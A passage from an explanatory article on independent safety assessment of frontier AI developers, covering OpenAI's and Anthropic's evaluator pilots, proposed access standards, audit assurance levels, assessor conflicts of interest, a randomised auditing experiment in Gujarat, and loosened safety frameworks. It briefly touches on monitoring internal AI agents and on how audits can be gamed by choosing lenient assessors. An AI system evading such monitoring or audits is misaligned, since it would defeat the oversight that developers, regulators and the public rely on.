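Some assessors agree that their access falls short. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. Apollo could make its complaint in public, which would have been harder under a contract with confidential terms.

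OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was opening some of its most sensitive research tools and models to them. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay is sensible if a report would reveal a security hole, but without a deadline, a developer could postpone bad news until after a release.

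Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to set it up, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, whose researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings.

OpenAI's pilots focus on models' alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, and METR's recent work inside Anthropic concerned AI research, so these agreements don't give an assessor the right to choose the checkpoint for a biological weapons test before release. Anthropic lists SecureBio among its evaluators, but METR has the deepest access.

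### Proposed standards for assessors

A week after the companies' promises, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent evaluators, published an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and other experts. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have the same level of access as a company's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff. It would allow redactions only for specific reasons, such as protecting intellectual property or public safety, and only through a time-limited process. Evaluators would also have full editorial control and direct contact with the company's board.

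Anthropic's terms for METR come closer to these conditions than OpenAI's pilots do, because METR has employee-like access. OpenAI meets some other conditions, such as using several organisations and giving Transluce a route to a board committee. But its list of approved employees is hard to reconcile with candid one-on-one communication, and its ban on publishing results about internal models is broader than a time-limited redaction.

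The letter also asks for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. The published agreements do little to guarantee this. A company may honour its current contract with an assessor that criticises it, then not invite that assessor back.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate concerns. It proposes starting with how companies monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months are only a start toward continuous assessment. Longer assessments would make it harder for a developer to prepare for a visit and let the assessor follow a model from training to release. However, an assessor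 that stays for years may grow close to the people it is supposed to check.

Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access, according to EconoTimes.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors do a time-limited assessment and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them.

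OpenAI's pilots probably belong near the lower end of the scale, since they are time-limited and the company controls most of the information. The highest level would need methods such as attestation and independent records of computing use, because auditors can't rule out a hidden model from conversations and documents alone. The levels would help readers compare audits, but they wouldn't oblige a developer to accept a demanding one.

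### Why an assessor may not use its powers

An assessor that depends on a developer for income has a reason to avoid upsetting it, even if the developer never threatens anyone. If the developer tends to rehire assessors who raise few objections, the others will lose business or become more cautious about objecting.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but assessors can still hope for future work. Transluce is doing its pilot without pay, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and equipment. Even unpaid assessors depend on access, because a non-profit that specialises in testing unreleased models has much less to offer its funders and readers if companies stop sharing those models.

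The choice of assessor can change the outcome even if every assessor is honest. Suppose four assessors use different methods and would therefore score the same model differently. Their scores average 51, with a standard deviation of 3, and the model passes if it scores below 50. An assessor picked at random would pass the model 37% of the time, but at least one of the four would pass it 84% of the time, the same as when a developer can choose among four versions of a model. A developer that had learned from past assessments which group tended to get the lowest scores could choose that group to improve its chance of passing.

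METR's record suggests that an evaluator can publicly criticise a developer without losing access. It criticised Anthropic's February report, and the company later gave it deeper access. Anthropic's criteria also require that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. But a new organisation with only one or two clients might feel less free to disagree than METR, which is well known and has a reputation to protect.

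### Random assignment in Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a way to reduce this conflict of interest in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and send the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

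The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly left about half under the ordinary system and changed the rules for the others:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
3. Other technicians measured a random sample of the same pollution sources again soon after the audit.
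4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but the independent checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. An AI developer might produce the same pattern by repeating a test until a model barely passed.

Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report that a plant met the limit when it didn't. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. The reduction was modest, but it shows that more honest measurement can change what companies do when a regulator uses the results.

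Because plants were randomly assigned to the old or new system, this is much stronger evidence than the comparisons of registered and unregistered studies in medicine and psychology. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. But the changes were introduced together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Assigning auditors at random might have achieved much less without the repeat measurements.

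A similar system for AI could pay assessors from a fee charged to developers. A regulator would keep a list of qualified organisations and randomly assign one to each model. A second organisation would then repeat a sample of the tests. This check could be more precise than in Gujarat, because a saved checkpoint stays the same while a factory's emissions can change from hour to hour.

However, few organisations can test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, so a random draw might involve only two or three names. Developers would also object to sharing their most sensitive models with an organisation they hadn't chosen. The regulator could address this by checking assessors' security before listing them and by letting developers reject an assessor for a documented conflict of interest. Developers are unlikely to create such a pool themselves. In Gujarat, the regulator already required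 the audits and could change who paid for them.

### Developers can rewrite their own frameworks

Even an independent assessor can only check a model against the rules in force, and developers write most of those rules. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests for catastrophic risks and responds to them. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model above "medium risk".

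The earlier limit applied to the risk that remained after OpenAI had added safeguards. OpenAI said that before it used the new exception to relax its requirements, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the decision publicly, and assess whether doing so would meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

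One argument for such an exception is that one company's restraint may prevent little harm if a dangerous capability is already widely available. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the conditions had been met. If other developers adopted the same exception, one careless release could also weaken everyone's standards. Fortune reported that experts disagreed about the revision and that several praised OpenAI for publishing the new framework voluntarily.

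Current laws make changes to a developer's framework more visible but don't prevent them. Developers that follow the EU code must keep a log explaining how and why they changed their framework, and must send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. California requires large developers to publish a materially changed framework and a justification within 30 days. A developer whose model was about to break its framework could therefore loosen the framework and release the model before the public saw the justification.
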